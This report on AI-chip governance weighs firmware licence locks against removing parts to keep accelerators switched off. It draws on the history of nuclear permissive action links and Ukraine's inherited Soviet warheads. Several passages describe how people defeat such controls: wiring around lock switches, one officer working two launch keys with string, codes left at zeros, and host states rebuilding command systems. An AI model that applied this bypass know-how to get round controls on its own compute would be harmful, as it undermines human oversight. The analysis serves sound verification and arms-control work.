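# Code Locks or Removed Parts: Two Ways to Keep AI Hardware Switched Off

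## Why AI hardware would be switched off, and two ways to do it

If countries agreed to cap or halt the training of the most capable AI systems, known as "frontier" systems, they would still have specialised chips that could train them. They would have to keep many of these chips switched off, possibly for years, while preserving the option of switching them on again if the agreement lapsed.

There are two broad ways to keep AI hardware switched off. A code lock is a mechanism that keeps a machine disabled until it receives a valid code. Physical removal means taking out parts that the machine needs and keeping them somewhere else. Both methods have been used in nuclear affairs, and manufacturers have put code locks on ordinary commercial goods. No state has yet used either method to keep a national stock of AI chips out of service.

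### The chips that already exist

The chips at issue are accelerators, also called AI chips, which are built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Analysts usually compare them in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware.

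Not all of that capacity was running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Anthropic, probably used less than half of this operating stock, so an agreement that covered only them would miss most of the hardware. According to estimates collected in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and 72% of the total since 2022 has ended up in the United States, compared with about 10% in China.

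A single accelerator would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers use a training cluster, in which thousands of accelerators on one fast network work on the same model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical size at the frontier. The largest single site that Epoch AI recorded in June 2025 held the equivalent of 300,000 H100s.

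*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would require states to find existing chips as well as control new ones. Although new production will soon dwarf the existing stock, it argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. Smuggling estimates support this argument. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is only about 3% of everything sold worldwide, but enough for six clusters of 100,000.

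### Breakout

Once the chips are found, governments still have to decide what to do with them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and forbids anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings, but it lets the monitored chips keep running existing AI models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips still exist and work, a country that decides to break the agreement may succeed before anyone can stop it.

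Arms controllers call this breakout, meaning a party's return to forbidden activity before the others can respond. In training, an H100 performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, so a cluster of 100,000 would pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours. Gaining anything decisive would take much longer, since the draft sets the limit low on purpose and several published models already exceed it. By contrast, Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips, as a compromise between safety and political feasibility, and rely on verification and a willingness to enforce.

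A pause can also become more fragile as it goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one of them six months ahead in AI. Both agree to stop, but the one behind secretly carries on. A secret effort begun at the start of the pause takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier, while one begun two years later takes only 5.74 months, because installed computing power in the model keeps doubling every six months. The leader's time to react, which Gan calls the response window, has roughly halved although the gap in capability is unchanged. On Gan's assumptions about costs, the agreement is worth keeping for both sides only while the window exceeds 6.89 months, and it stops exceeding that in month 18.9. The numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate any real country's position.

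Gan does not model disabled chips. If a cheating state had to unlock or reassemble its machines before it could train anything, that delay would add to the catch-up time. The delay would help the other side most if they could see the work begin.

### How a chip asks for permission

A code lock on an accelerator relies on firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts it and controls its basic functions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its glossary entry *firmware* that these programs are stored in memory that cannot change while they run. A manufacturer can still replace them between runs, so *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats firmware updates as a way to give chips new locks without redesigning the hardware.

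The lock also needs to tell genuine codes from forged ones, which it can do with digital signatures. The signer computes a number from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that number, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the secret key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature exposes unauthorised changes to the data and identifies the signer.

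Suppose chip 4071 leaves the factory with a licensing authority's public key stored inside it and firmware that lets it compute only with permission. When it powers up, the chip generates a random number, say 83516, and sends it to the authority with its serial number. To allow about a month of work, the authority writes a message that names chip 4071, repeats 83516 and grants 10^21 operations. It signs the message with its secret key and sends it back. The chip checks the signature, the serial number and the random number. If all of them match, it starts computing, and a counter runs down from 10^21. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until a new message arrives.

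The signed message is a licence that lets a particular chip run for a limited time or amount of computation. The random number is a nonce, a number used once, and in practice would be far longer than five digits. Changing 10^21 to 10^24 makes the signature invalid. The licence won't work on chip 4072 because the serial number is different, and it won't work again next month because the chip will have generated a new nonce. These checks don't help if the owner can replace the firmware that performs them or swap the stored public key for another.

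Versions of the idea appear throughout the literature on governing AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a dedicated security module that blocks a chip whose "operating licence" is out of date. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that if licences have a time limit, the authority can revoke one by not renewing it. Newspaper talk of AI "kill switches" is mostly not about switching off hardware. Most of the projects described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) monitor AI agents and halt the ones that misbehave, and only the CNAS proposal acts on the chips.

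The keyholder is the person or body that has the secret codes or signing keys, and the host is the party that has the locked or dismantled equipment on its territory or premises. The two may be rivals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any one of them can stop development by withholding its key.

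For physical removal, technicians take out the accelerators, or another part the cluster needs for training, and put them in storage. This involves no cryptography, but the parties have to agree on where the storage site is, who guards it, and who may open it.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a code lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. De-alerting means changing nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch, in some versions by taking parts off missiles and storing them elsewhere.

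PALs entered AI policy through *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of what governments might do with control over computing hardware. The comparison appears only in a passage on preventing risky training runs through "multiparty control", which the paper calls speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Under this scheme, several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body, would all have to sign a job cryptographically before the chips would process it. The paper cites PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. It credits this arrangement with reducing the risk from error or malice and making decisions more accountable.

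Sastry and colleagues do not argue that PALs have withstood attack, or that a similar device could keep a rival state's chips switched off. They discuss chips that stop working when a licence expires in the preceding passage, on remote enforcement, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

To approve a training run, the signatories must know what the run is, and the hardware must be able to tell the approved job from any other. Sastry and colleagues note that the signatories need enough detail to judge the run, but the developer has commercial reasons to withhold it. They also worry that a veto meant to spread power could concentrate it in whoever can block everyone else. A licence like the one chip 4071 received requires no information about the job. Once it turns the chip on, the owner may compute anything within the allowance. A PAL is similarly crude, since its code unlocks the weapon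 whatever the target. The operating licence therefore resembles a PAL more closely than the approval of runs does, even though Sastry and colleagues apply the comparison to the approval of runs. Later papers differ in how clearly they separate the two ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses "multiparty control" only for the power to begin a frontier training run, while *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats signatures on particular runs as a type of licence.

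### Four questions to ask of any lock or removal

Nuclear weapons, reactors, tractors and chips differ in most respects, but the same four questions apply to each attempt to keep them switched off.

When assessing how well a measure resists tampering, engineers distinguish equipment that is tamper-resistant (hard to interfere with), tamper-evident (interference leaves a trace) and tamper-responding (the device disables itself when someone interferes with it). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that seals and cameras help catch violators but prevent violations only if enforcement follows. According to CNAS, the security features on existing commercial chips are generally not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand.

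Re-enablement time is how long equipment takes to work again after the decision to switch it back on. A state that fears being caught unprepared by a rival wants its own re-enablement time to be short and the rival's to be long, but an agreement on equal terms cannot give it both. A code lock has one re-enablement time for a host that receives the code and another for a host that has to defeat the lock.

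Insiders include the engineer with access to the signing key, the technician who loads firmware, and the guard at the storage site. The risk they pose depends on how many of them would have to act together and how much equipment a single disloyal one could release. A keyholder that withholds a code the agreement requires it to issue is also an insider problem.

Scher and colleagues say that, with present technology, another party would struggle to check that the measure is in place. Inspectors cannot confirm that chips are idle without first knowing where they are, and an owner who dislikes a new firmware lock can choose not to install the update.

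### Three opponents

The answers depend on who is trying to switch the equipment back on. CNAS classifies chip security settings as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and similar categories suit locks and removal in general.

A thief has a few machines, limited tools and little or no help from the manufacturer. Much of the work on chip locks starts from theft or the closely related case of smuggling. For example, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents its design first as a defence against theft and diversion. A lock is good enough against theft if it makes a stolen chip worthless to its buyer, even when a national laboratory could open it.

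A host state that acts openly has all the machines and its own engineers, and it can expel the inspectors and cut the seals. The other parties would learn nothing new from tamper evidence. The number of weeks or months of work the state needs to get a cluster running after its announcement matters more. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, intervention.

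A host state that acts in secret has the same laboratories but must leave no trace an inspector would find. It may open a handful of chips, report them as broken, and look for a method that works on the rest. It can also keep undeclared chips that never had a lock. A seal or a camera may be more useful against this host than a stronger casing, provided that someone checks it often enough and the other parties would act on the findings.

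## Permissive action links on American nuclear weapons

During the 1950s the United States put nuclear weapons on the aircraft and missiles of its NATO allies in Europe. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), it did so because it feared a Soviet armoured invasion and keeping a large enough American army there was politically impossible. Under American law, only the president could decide to use these weapons, but many of them were on aircraft with foreign crews.

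In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as their scientific adviser. In Germany and Turkey they found fully operational bombs on aircraft ready to take off, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When questioned, the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot a pilot who tried to leave without authority, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

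A suitable lock already existed, though its inventor had built it for another purpose. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts its history from inside Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. The account became public only in 2022, after a request by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington. Sandia protected missile warheads against accidents with sensors that completed the arming circuit only after the warhead had undergone the forces of a real flight. A nuclear demolition charge doesn't fly, so a sensor would have no such forces to detect. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had therefore invented a switch inside the weapon that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Agnew had heard about the switch at a routine briefing, and after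 the tour he realised that it could also keep a weapon unusable until someone sent the code.

The armed services disliked the idea. Some of the high-level studies that followed in 1961 concluded that guards and procedures were enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link". They resented the suggestion that American troops were untrustworthy, and they feared that a lock would make weapons less reliable. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals thought President Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign of distrust. The Soviets would be unable to use any locked weapons they captured, so the weapons could go nearer the front line, and this won the services over.

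### What Kennedy ordered

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the text and the memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, whose advice Kennedy acted on.

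Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stop a single deranged person;
2. meet the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
4. keep a weapon unusable after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it.

Existing precautions already partly met the first aim. Wiesner wrote that the fourth could not be met until someone developed a weapon that would destroy itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock. The first PALs therefore went ahead without full protection against a host state that openly takes over the equipment, which is the hardest opponent an AI agreement would face.

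For most bombs and the longer-range missiles, Wiesner's plan called for an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a stopgap that combined a code lock with a removable part. A mechanical combination lock would cover a socket, and the bomb would work only with an arming plug in that socket. The plugs, like those for short-range missiles and 8-inch artillery shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents.

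Any level of command could hold the codes. Wiesner pointed out that in an emergency the American custodian at the base could have them, which would make the weapons as ready to use as they were without locks. This reassured the generals, but it also meant that the strength of the lock would depend on who had been given the codes, which nobody could determine by inspecting the bomb.

The memorandum listed five versions of the programme with their costs. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert. The largest, at $23.4 million, covered everything committed to NATO, including American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the largest and also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

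### From three digits to twelve

American PALs went through a series of types, which the government labelled by letter. Some details are secret and published lists differ slightly, but the main features are well established.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Two people could each hold part of the longer codes |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
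| Category B | 4 digits | Worked from an aircraft cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limited wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted several unlock codes, as well as codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes |

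A longer code helps most when a thief can keep guessing. If each attempt takes ten seconds, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes about 28 hours. Trying every six-digit code takes about 116 days, and every twelve-digit code more than 300,000 years. A limit on wrong tries makes even a short code hard to guess. If a lock allows ten attempts (the real number is secret), a thief has one chance in 100,000 of guessing a six-digit code. Category D locks had six valid unlock codes so that commanders could release different groups of weapons separately, which raises the chance of guessing one of them to about one in 17,000.

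A code that stays the same for years becomes known to more and more people as officers move to other posts and messages go astray. Changing the code, known as rekeying, addresses this danger. With Category B and later types, a unit could set a new code without taking the weapon apart.

### Picking the lock and going around it

An attacker without the code can try to discover it, or bypass the lock and arm the weapon another way. Sandia worked on both problems, and from the early 1960s it had some of its engineers attack the locks their colleagues designed.

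The first electromechanical switch was noisy, and its designers worried that the sound might give the code away. Sandia sent a prototype to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking organisation, whose specialists failed to pick it in about two weeks of trying. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the inventor, was not satisfied, and he found a way to pick the code after what Stevens calls "highly imaginative experiments". Stevens suggests that deep knowledge of small switches may have mattered more than the tester's independence. The episode also shows that a short test can prove little, even when very good outsiders carry it out.

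Bypassing the lock was the more serious threat. The defense against it developed in several steps, each addressing a weakness in the one before.

In a memorandum of January 1961, Agnew proposed interrupting the circuits that arm the weapon. An implosion bomb fires its detonators from a bank of capacitors, which must first charge to a high voltage. If a coded switch breaks the charging circuit, the detonators have no energy to fire. The switch has to break a connection that the weapon cannot work without, because an attacker can use any second route to the capacitors.

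Engineers attached some early locks to the weapon's wiring where a technician could reach them. Anyone who understood the circuit could bypass the lock by joining the wires on either side of it, as a car thief does with an ignition switch. Some designers disguised the switch with false markings, but these could fool only people without a manual. Stevens, who took over Sandia's weapon-safety work in 1961, found that the armed services' manuals and training courses described the circuits in extreme detail, and he warned that the manuals and courses were a weak point.

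Later designs put the switch deep inside the weapon, with only a cable and a connector on the outside. To bypass it, an attacker had to take the weapon apart and reassemble it correctly. This would stop a soldier on a runway, but would only delay a government with a workshop, competent engineers and a few weeks.

The last step was a system that would make the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with its PAL. Livermore, the second American weapons-design laboratory, began work on it in 1961 and showed by 1964 that the approach worked. A protective skin surrounds the lock or the whole weapon, and breaking through it damages the weapon so badly that it cannot be repaired in the field. In the terms used for AI chips, the PAL had gone from tamper-resistant to tamper-responding. Some designers of future AI chips pursue a related aim by spreading many small locks through the circuit, so that an attacker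 has no single part to bypass.

The armed services did not adopt the new system at once. According to Stevens, Sandia had finished the advanced development by mid-1965, and the technology then went on the shelf "to await a customer". It later entered service in Category D and F weapons.

### How much is known

The strongest public claim for these later locks comes from Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's 1987 book on nuclear controls. They reported a belief that a thief with the weapon, a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not set it off without the code. If true, that would meet Wiesner's fourth aim, but no published test supports it. An American admiral had been more cautious in testimony to Congress in 1976, saying only that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

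Nobody outside the secret programmes knows exactly how the locks work. Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who has never held a security clearance, spent years collecting declassified papers and concluded that he knew nothing definite about the mechanism. He considers it reasonably well documented that the early locks were electromechanical, that the newest contain a microprocessor, that a tamper-resistant skin protects them, and that too many wrong codes disable the weapon permanently. He adds that it "does not appear to be possible" to bypass a Category F lock.

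Bellovin labels everything beyond this as hypothesis. He guesses that the original PALs used rotors, like those in wartime cipher machines, to control the high-voltage path to the detonators. He also guesses that newer weapons store their firing program in encrypted form, so that the code works as a decryption key and the weapon contains no usable instructions without it. This design would be attractive because an attacker who removed the lock would gain nothing, but Bellovin notes that it gives strong protection only if the firing sequence has to be complex. He found no published evidence for a popular variant, in which the code unlocks the precise timing of the explosive charges, and thinks it would be very difficult to build for a bomb with a spherical core.

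PALs may also have a historical link to the digital signatures that chip licences would rely on. A retired chief cryptographer of the NSA said that Memorandum 160 led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Bellovin obtained the memorandum and found nothing in it that settles the matter. He suspects that the need to prove who had sent an arming code led to digital signatures, but offers this only as a hypothesis. The PAL codes are too short for any known public-key system. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it.

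### A bomb that has to go back to the factory

After a lockout or an attempted break-in, a Category D or F weapon has to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly. For a bomb in Germany, that means crossing the Atlantic, and in a war its owner would probably lose the use of it. Wiesner's memorandum had nevertheless called for a self-destructing weapon from the start.

Someone who has the right code should rarely trigger the mechanism, so it mainly hinders attackers. When a mistake does trigger it, the United States loses the use of one weapon out of thousands. If the mechanism is too hard to trigger, someone may set off a nuclear explosion that no president ordered. Because the second error is so much worse, it makes sense to accept many disabled bombs to avoid one stolen bomb that works.

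The trip to the factory also widens the gap between the two re-enablement times. A crew with the code can unlock the weapon where it stands, while anyone without it has to rebuild the weapon, and the people who know how work at a plant in the United States. The protection would be much weaker against a host that had its own weapons plant.

The mechanism also lets a hostile insider who can reach the keypad disable a weapon by deliberately entering wrong codes. The United States could tolerate this during the Cold War because a disabled bomb endangered nobody nearby and the country had many others. An owner of a few hundred thousand expensive chips might find the risk harder to accept.

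### Two people and eight zeros

PALs were not the only protection against insiders. An older one, the two-person rule, required two qualified people to be present, watching each other, whenever anyone came near a nuclear weapon or its controls. Split codes applied the same principle to the lock by giving each of two officers only part of the number.

Splitting a short code between two officers gives weak protection against a disloyal one. In one arrangement for a five-digit mechanical lock, both officers knew the middle digit and each knew two of the others. A disloyal officer therefore had only two digits to guess, or 100 possibilities. At ten seconds a try, and with no limit on wrong attempts, the officer could try them all within 17 minutes.

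Launch crews found ways around the two-person rule as well. Launching a Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos in the United States, required two officers to turn two keys several metres apart within a few seconds. According to Bellovin, going by what he had read, launch officers kept discovering independently that one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string. The officer tied the spoon to one key and pulled the string while turning the other.

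In the best-known story about nuclear codes, the secret code for unlocking these same missiles was eight zeros. The story comes from Bruce Blair, who according to the National Park Service served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and worked as a Minuteman launch officer. He set out his evidence in Blair (2015). Each underground control centre had a panel with eight thumbwheels, and the missiles would not respond to a launch command until the crew had sent an enabling code from this panel. The 1973 technical manual stated that in normal conditions the wheels "will be set at 00000000". The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering another number. Blair says that he and thousands of others left the wheels at zero throughout the firing procedure.

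In 1977, by this account, the Air Force replaced the panels. Crews then had to dial in a code that higher command would send with the order to fire, and the 1978 manual includes a new step for doing so. The motive was partly money. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted fewer crews working longer hours, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. Many already did, in breach of the two-person rule. The command needed a technical barrier to make up for relaxing that rule. Bellovin instead attributes the change to Blair alerting Congress, but the command's own history for 1977, which Blair quotes, supports the explanation about sleeping crews.

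The House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force about the story. In January 2014 the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The reply also described separate steps for enabling and launching a missile, with codes that the control centres do not store, according to the extracts in Commonplace Facts (2020). Blair objected that the Air Force was describing the post-1977 system as though it had always existed.

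The Air Force's denial may not contradict Blair's claim. It denied that anyone had used such a code to enable a missile. No crew ever received a wartime order to fire, so the denial could be literally true even if the wheels stood at zero for fifteen years. Blair's case also has a gap. The manual gives the setting for "normal conditions", but for what happened during a launch he relies on his own memory and on the missing step in the checklist. The most useful evidence is the 1977 history, which does not mention zeros but shows that the crews had had the enabling code. It records that the command had to remove the code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability".

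The story also does not mean that one person could have started a war by dialling zeros, because the crew still had to turn the keys. The panel was a different device from the PALs on weapons in Europe. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on PALs for Minuteman until it had a feasibility report.

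The lock failed in this case because its owner did not want it to work. According to Blair's earlier account in IFLScience, Strategic Air Command worried less about unauthorised launches than about being unable to fire quickly when ordered. Sandia's attack teams could not have caught the problem because they examined hardware and left code handling to others. A government that agreed to lock its own AI chips, but feared it might need them quickly, would have the same reason to keep the codes close to the machines.

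### Twenty years of fitting locks

Some accounts say that the European programme was complete by September 1962, at a cost of $23 million. The cost matches Wiesner's estimate, and Stevens gives the same sum for the extra money that the government provided, but the date must be wrong. Wiesner expected the work to last until August 1964. In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), which would be odd if the work were already finished. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the president's permission.

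The starting date is uncertain too. Sandia National Laboratories' *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest* dates the PAL's introduction to 1960, which fits the invention of the switch better than its use on weapons. Stevens, who relied on colleagues for this part, writes that the first kits reached Air Force units in 1961. But in May 1962, Wiesner was still saying that production and installation could begin soon.

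The gaps lasted much longer than scheduled. In 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many short-range weapons still had no PALs and that some commanders in those countries wanted to get hold of them. Closing the gaps took about two more years. Documents at the National Security Archive show that American officials were still anxious about their weapons in Turkey in mid-1975, when the Turks began to shut American bases after Congress cut off military aid.

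In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. Some later accounts seem to misread this figure as covering the entire American arsenal. Wiesner had recommended these locks in 1962 as an interim measure for bombs that could not be fitted with anything better. Some of the locks remained in use until at least 1987, and the Navy's submarine missiles received a comparable control only around 1997.

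Some of the delay was technical. Stevens mentions unreliable batteries and chargers, and also mentions troops who resented equipment they thought civilians had forced on them. The delay happened even though the president had ordered the locks, the project had money, a working prototype and top priority, and the government owned the weapons. An agreement to lock AI chips would involve far more devices, many held by companies or governments that had not asked for a lock.

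### Why Pakistan did not want an American lock

The United States has sometimes wanted other countries to have PALs, since an unauthorised launch is dangerous whoever owns the missile. In 1971 it offered the technology to the Soviet Union. The Soviets declined and, as Bellovin recounts, continued to rely on people watching other people, using the army, the secret police and a political officer. The United States helped France indirectly. Because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what Americans could say about weapon design, French scientists described their own plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. When China asked for the technology in the 1990s, the US government refused, saying that an answer would reveal too much about American warheads.

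After 2001 many American experts regarded Pakistan's arsenal as the one most exposed to terrorists, and some wanted to share PALs with Pakistan. The American government decided that it could not legally do so. Instead it spent about $100 million on a secret programme of other assistance, including helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. Pakistan also objected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States turn off Pakistan's weapons. American officials believe that Pakistan went on to develop its own version of the PAL.

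Pakistan's fear was reasonable because a Category D PAL already accepts several kinds of code, including some that disable the weapon. An extra code known only to the manufacturer could not be detected from the outside. To rule one out, Pakistani engineers would have had to examine every circuit and line of software, and the Americans would have had to reveal how to defeat their own locks. Fitting the device deep inside a Pakistani warhead would also have required Pakistan to show American engineers how the warhead worked.

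PALs are also hard to verify. A foreign inspector trying to confirm that an American bomb had a working PAL would see only a connector, because the lock is inside the weapon. Entering a wrong code and seeing nothing happen would prove little, because a dummy lock would pass the same test. Too many wrong codes would also disable the bomb. X-rays might reveal the mechanism, but the protective barrier on some weapons detects X-rays because an attacker might use them to study the lock.

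Even a genuine lock might have a way around it. Stevens describes how the B61-5 bomb had two safety devices against accidental detonation and a switch on its case that bypassed one of them. The Air Force used the bypass on alert aircraft in Europe because the ageing F-4 fighter could not send the necessary signal in flight. The bypassed device was not a PAL, but an inspector would have to confirm that the PAL had no such switch.

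The inspector would then need to know who held the codes, which can't be learned by examining the bomb. A panel that accepts only a secret number from the president may be physically identical to one that everybody knows is set to zeros. A rival government would have much less information than members of Congress, who had legal powers to question the Air Force and still could not get an agreed answer about the Minuteman panels almost forty years after the change.

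A foreign state could perhaps gain some confidence in the lock by helping to design it, choosing at random which finished units to take apart, and monitoring the rest. For nuclear weapons, this would expose secrets that no government has been willing to share. The American programme never needed such an arrangement because the United States built the locks, owned the weapons and kept the codes, and its allies only had to accept the result. Ukraine had far more reason to test one after 1991, when it had Soviet warheads on its territory but no codes.

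## Soviet warheads in Ukraine: possession without the codes, 1991 to 1996

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, which only Moscow could launch. Unlike a thief at an air base, Ukraine had missile factories, engineers who had worked on the Soviet arsenal, and more than four years before the last warhead left.

The strategic weapons in Ukraine, those built for intercontinental range, were 176 missiles in silos and the nuclear cruise missiles carried by 44 long-range bombers. According to Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, the silos held 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten, a total of 1,240 warheads. Published counts of the cruise missiles range from 588 to more than 1,000.

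Ukraine also had about 2,600 shorter-range "tactical" weapons. The last of them left for Russia in May 1992, according to Skootsky (1995), *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament*. The silo missiles and their 30,000 troops could not be moved quickly, as Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017) point out in *Interpreting the Bomb*. They stayed in place, under controls the Soviet Union had installed.

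### Guards, commanders and codes

In December 1991 the four new states with strategic weapons (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) put those weapons under a joint command. The four presidents were formally supposed to decide together on any launch, over a special telephone line, but in practice launch authority lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the joint commander, Marshal Shaposhnikov. Kazakhstan's president said that Yeltsin had also issued a secret decree allowing himself to act alone in an emergency.

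The troops around the weapons changed allegiance in stages. The bomber units and many missile units had sworn the Ukrainian military oath by mid-1992, and the guards at the four central warhead stores had sworn it by mid-1993. The top commanders of the missile forces kept their Soviet oath until early 1994, so for some months soldiers loyal to Kyiv guarded the stores while the missile commanders remained outside the Ukrainian chain of command.

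The official history by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, as quoted by the Cato Institute, places "preplanned launch codes" in the rocket army's underground command centres and the authority to launch in Moscow. Some codes may therefore have been on Ukrainian soil, although the usual summary is that Ukraine had the weapons and Russia had the codes. If so, preventing an unauthorised launch depended partly on the officers who looked after the codes.

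### What the locks were attached to

Many accounts say that Ukraine lacked the codes for the weapons' PALs, but only the bombers' cruise missiles clearly had locks of that kind.

The silo missiles depended on a command system that linked their bases to Moscow by underground cable and included devices to block unauthorised access. A host attacking this kind of lock does not need the code, however long it is, because it can disconnect the old command system and build another. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer who had become a specialist in Soviet nuclear command, thought Ukraine's easiest route was to build its own guidance system and blocking devices for the SS-24s.

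Moscow seems to have used both code locks and the removal of parts to secure the bombers' weapons. The cruise missiles' locks used Russian codes, and *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair 1993) reports a belief that Russia had earlier removed some of the missiles' guidance components. Even so, Blair considered strategic aviation the least protected part of the Soviet strategic forces. In a later assessment, quoted by Sinovets and Budjeryn, he called the cruise-missile PALs "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

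Ukraine also wanted its own lock. President Leonid Kravchuk worried that Moscow might launch missiles from Ukrainian soil and leave Ukrainians to suffer the retaliation. In April 1992 his Defence Council asked about a "blocking button". Yakiv Aizenberg, the head of Khartron, which designed missile guidance systems in Kharkiv, told the council that nobody could add one to the command system without Russian consent.

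By September Kravchuk had settled for a procedure in which he and the rocket army's commander, General Mikhtyuk, would exchange codes. The procedure apparently included no device that could stop a launch, and it relied on Mikhtyuk to consult Kravchuk after receiving an order from Moscow. Schemes that give several governments a veto over AI training would face the same difficulty if they tried to add the veto to hardware that one party already controlled.

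### How long would it have taken?

Estimates from the time run from a few months to a year and a half, but they measure different jobs.

Blair gave the shortest estimate, in the summer of 1993. He thought that if Ukraine seized the missile forces intact, it might get around the Russian locking devices rapidly. The one major hurdle left would be programming new targets into the missiles' computers, and the whole task might take "several months". His estimate assumed that Russia would not interfere, although he also warned that it might resist with military force.

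Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to decipher the electronic codes. The officers thought Ukraine was most interested in the cruise missiles and bombs. They had a motive to sound alarmed, since Russia wanted the West to put pressure on Kyiv.

Sinovets and Budjeryn give a range of 6 to 18 months for Ukraine to gain launch control, citing two 1993 analyses by Martin DeWing and William Kincade. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) gives 12 to 18 months for "complete operational control" and attributes the figure to unnamed Western analysts.

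Nobody tested these figures, which are informed guesses about equipment whose details were secret. The shortest holds only if the keyholder does nothing for months while the host works on the lock.

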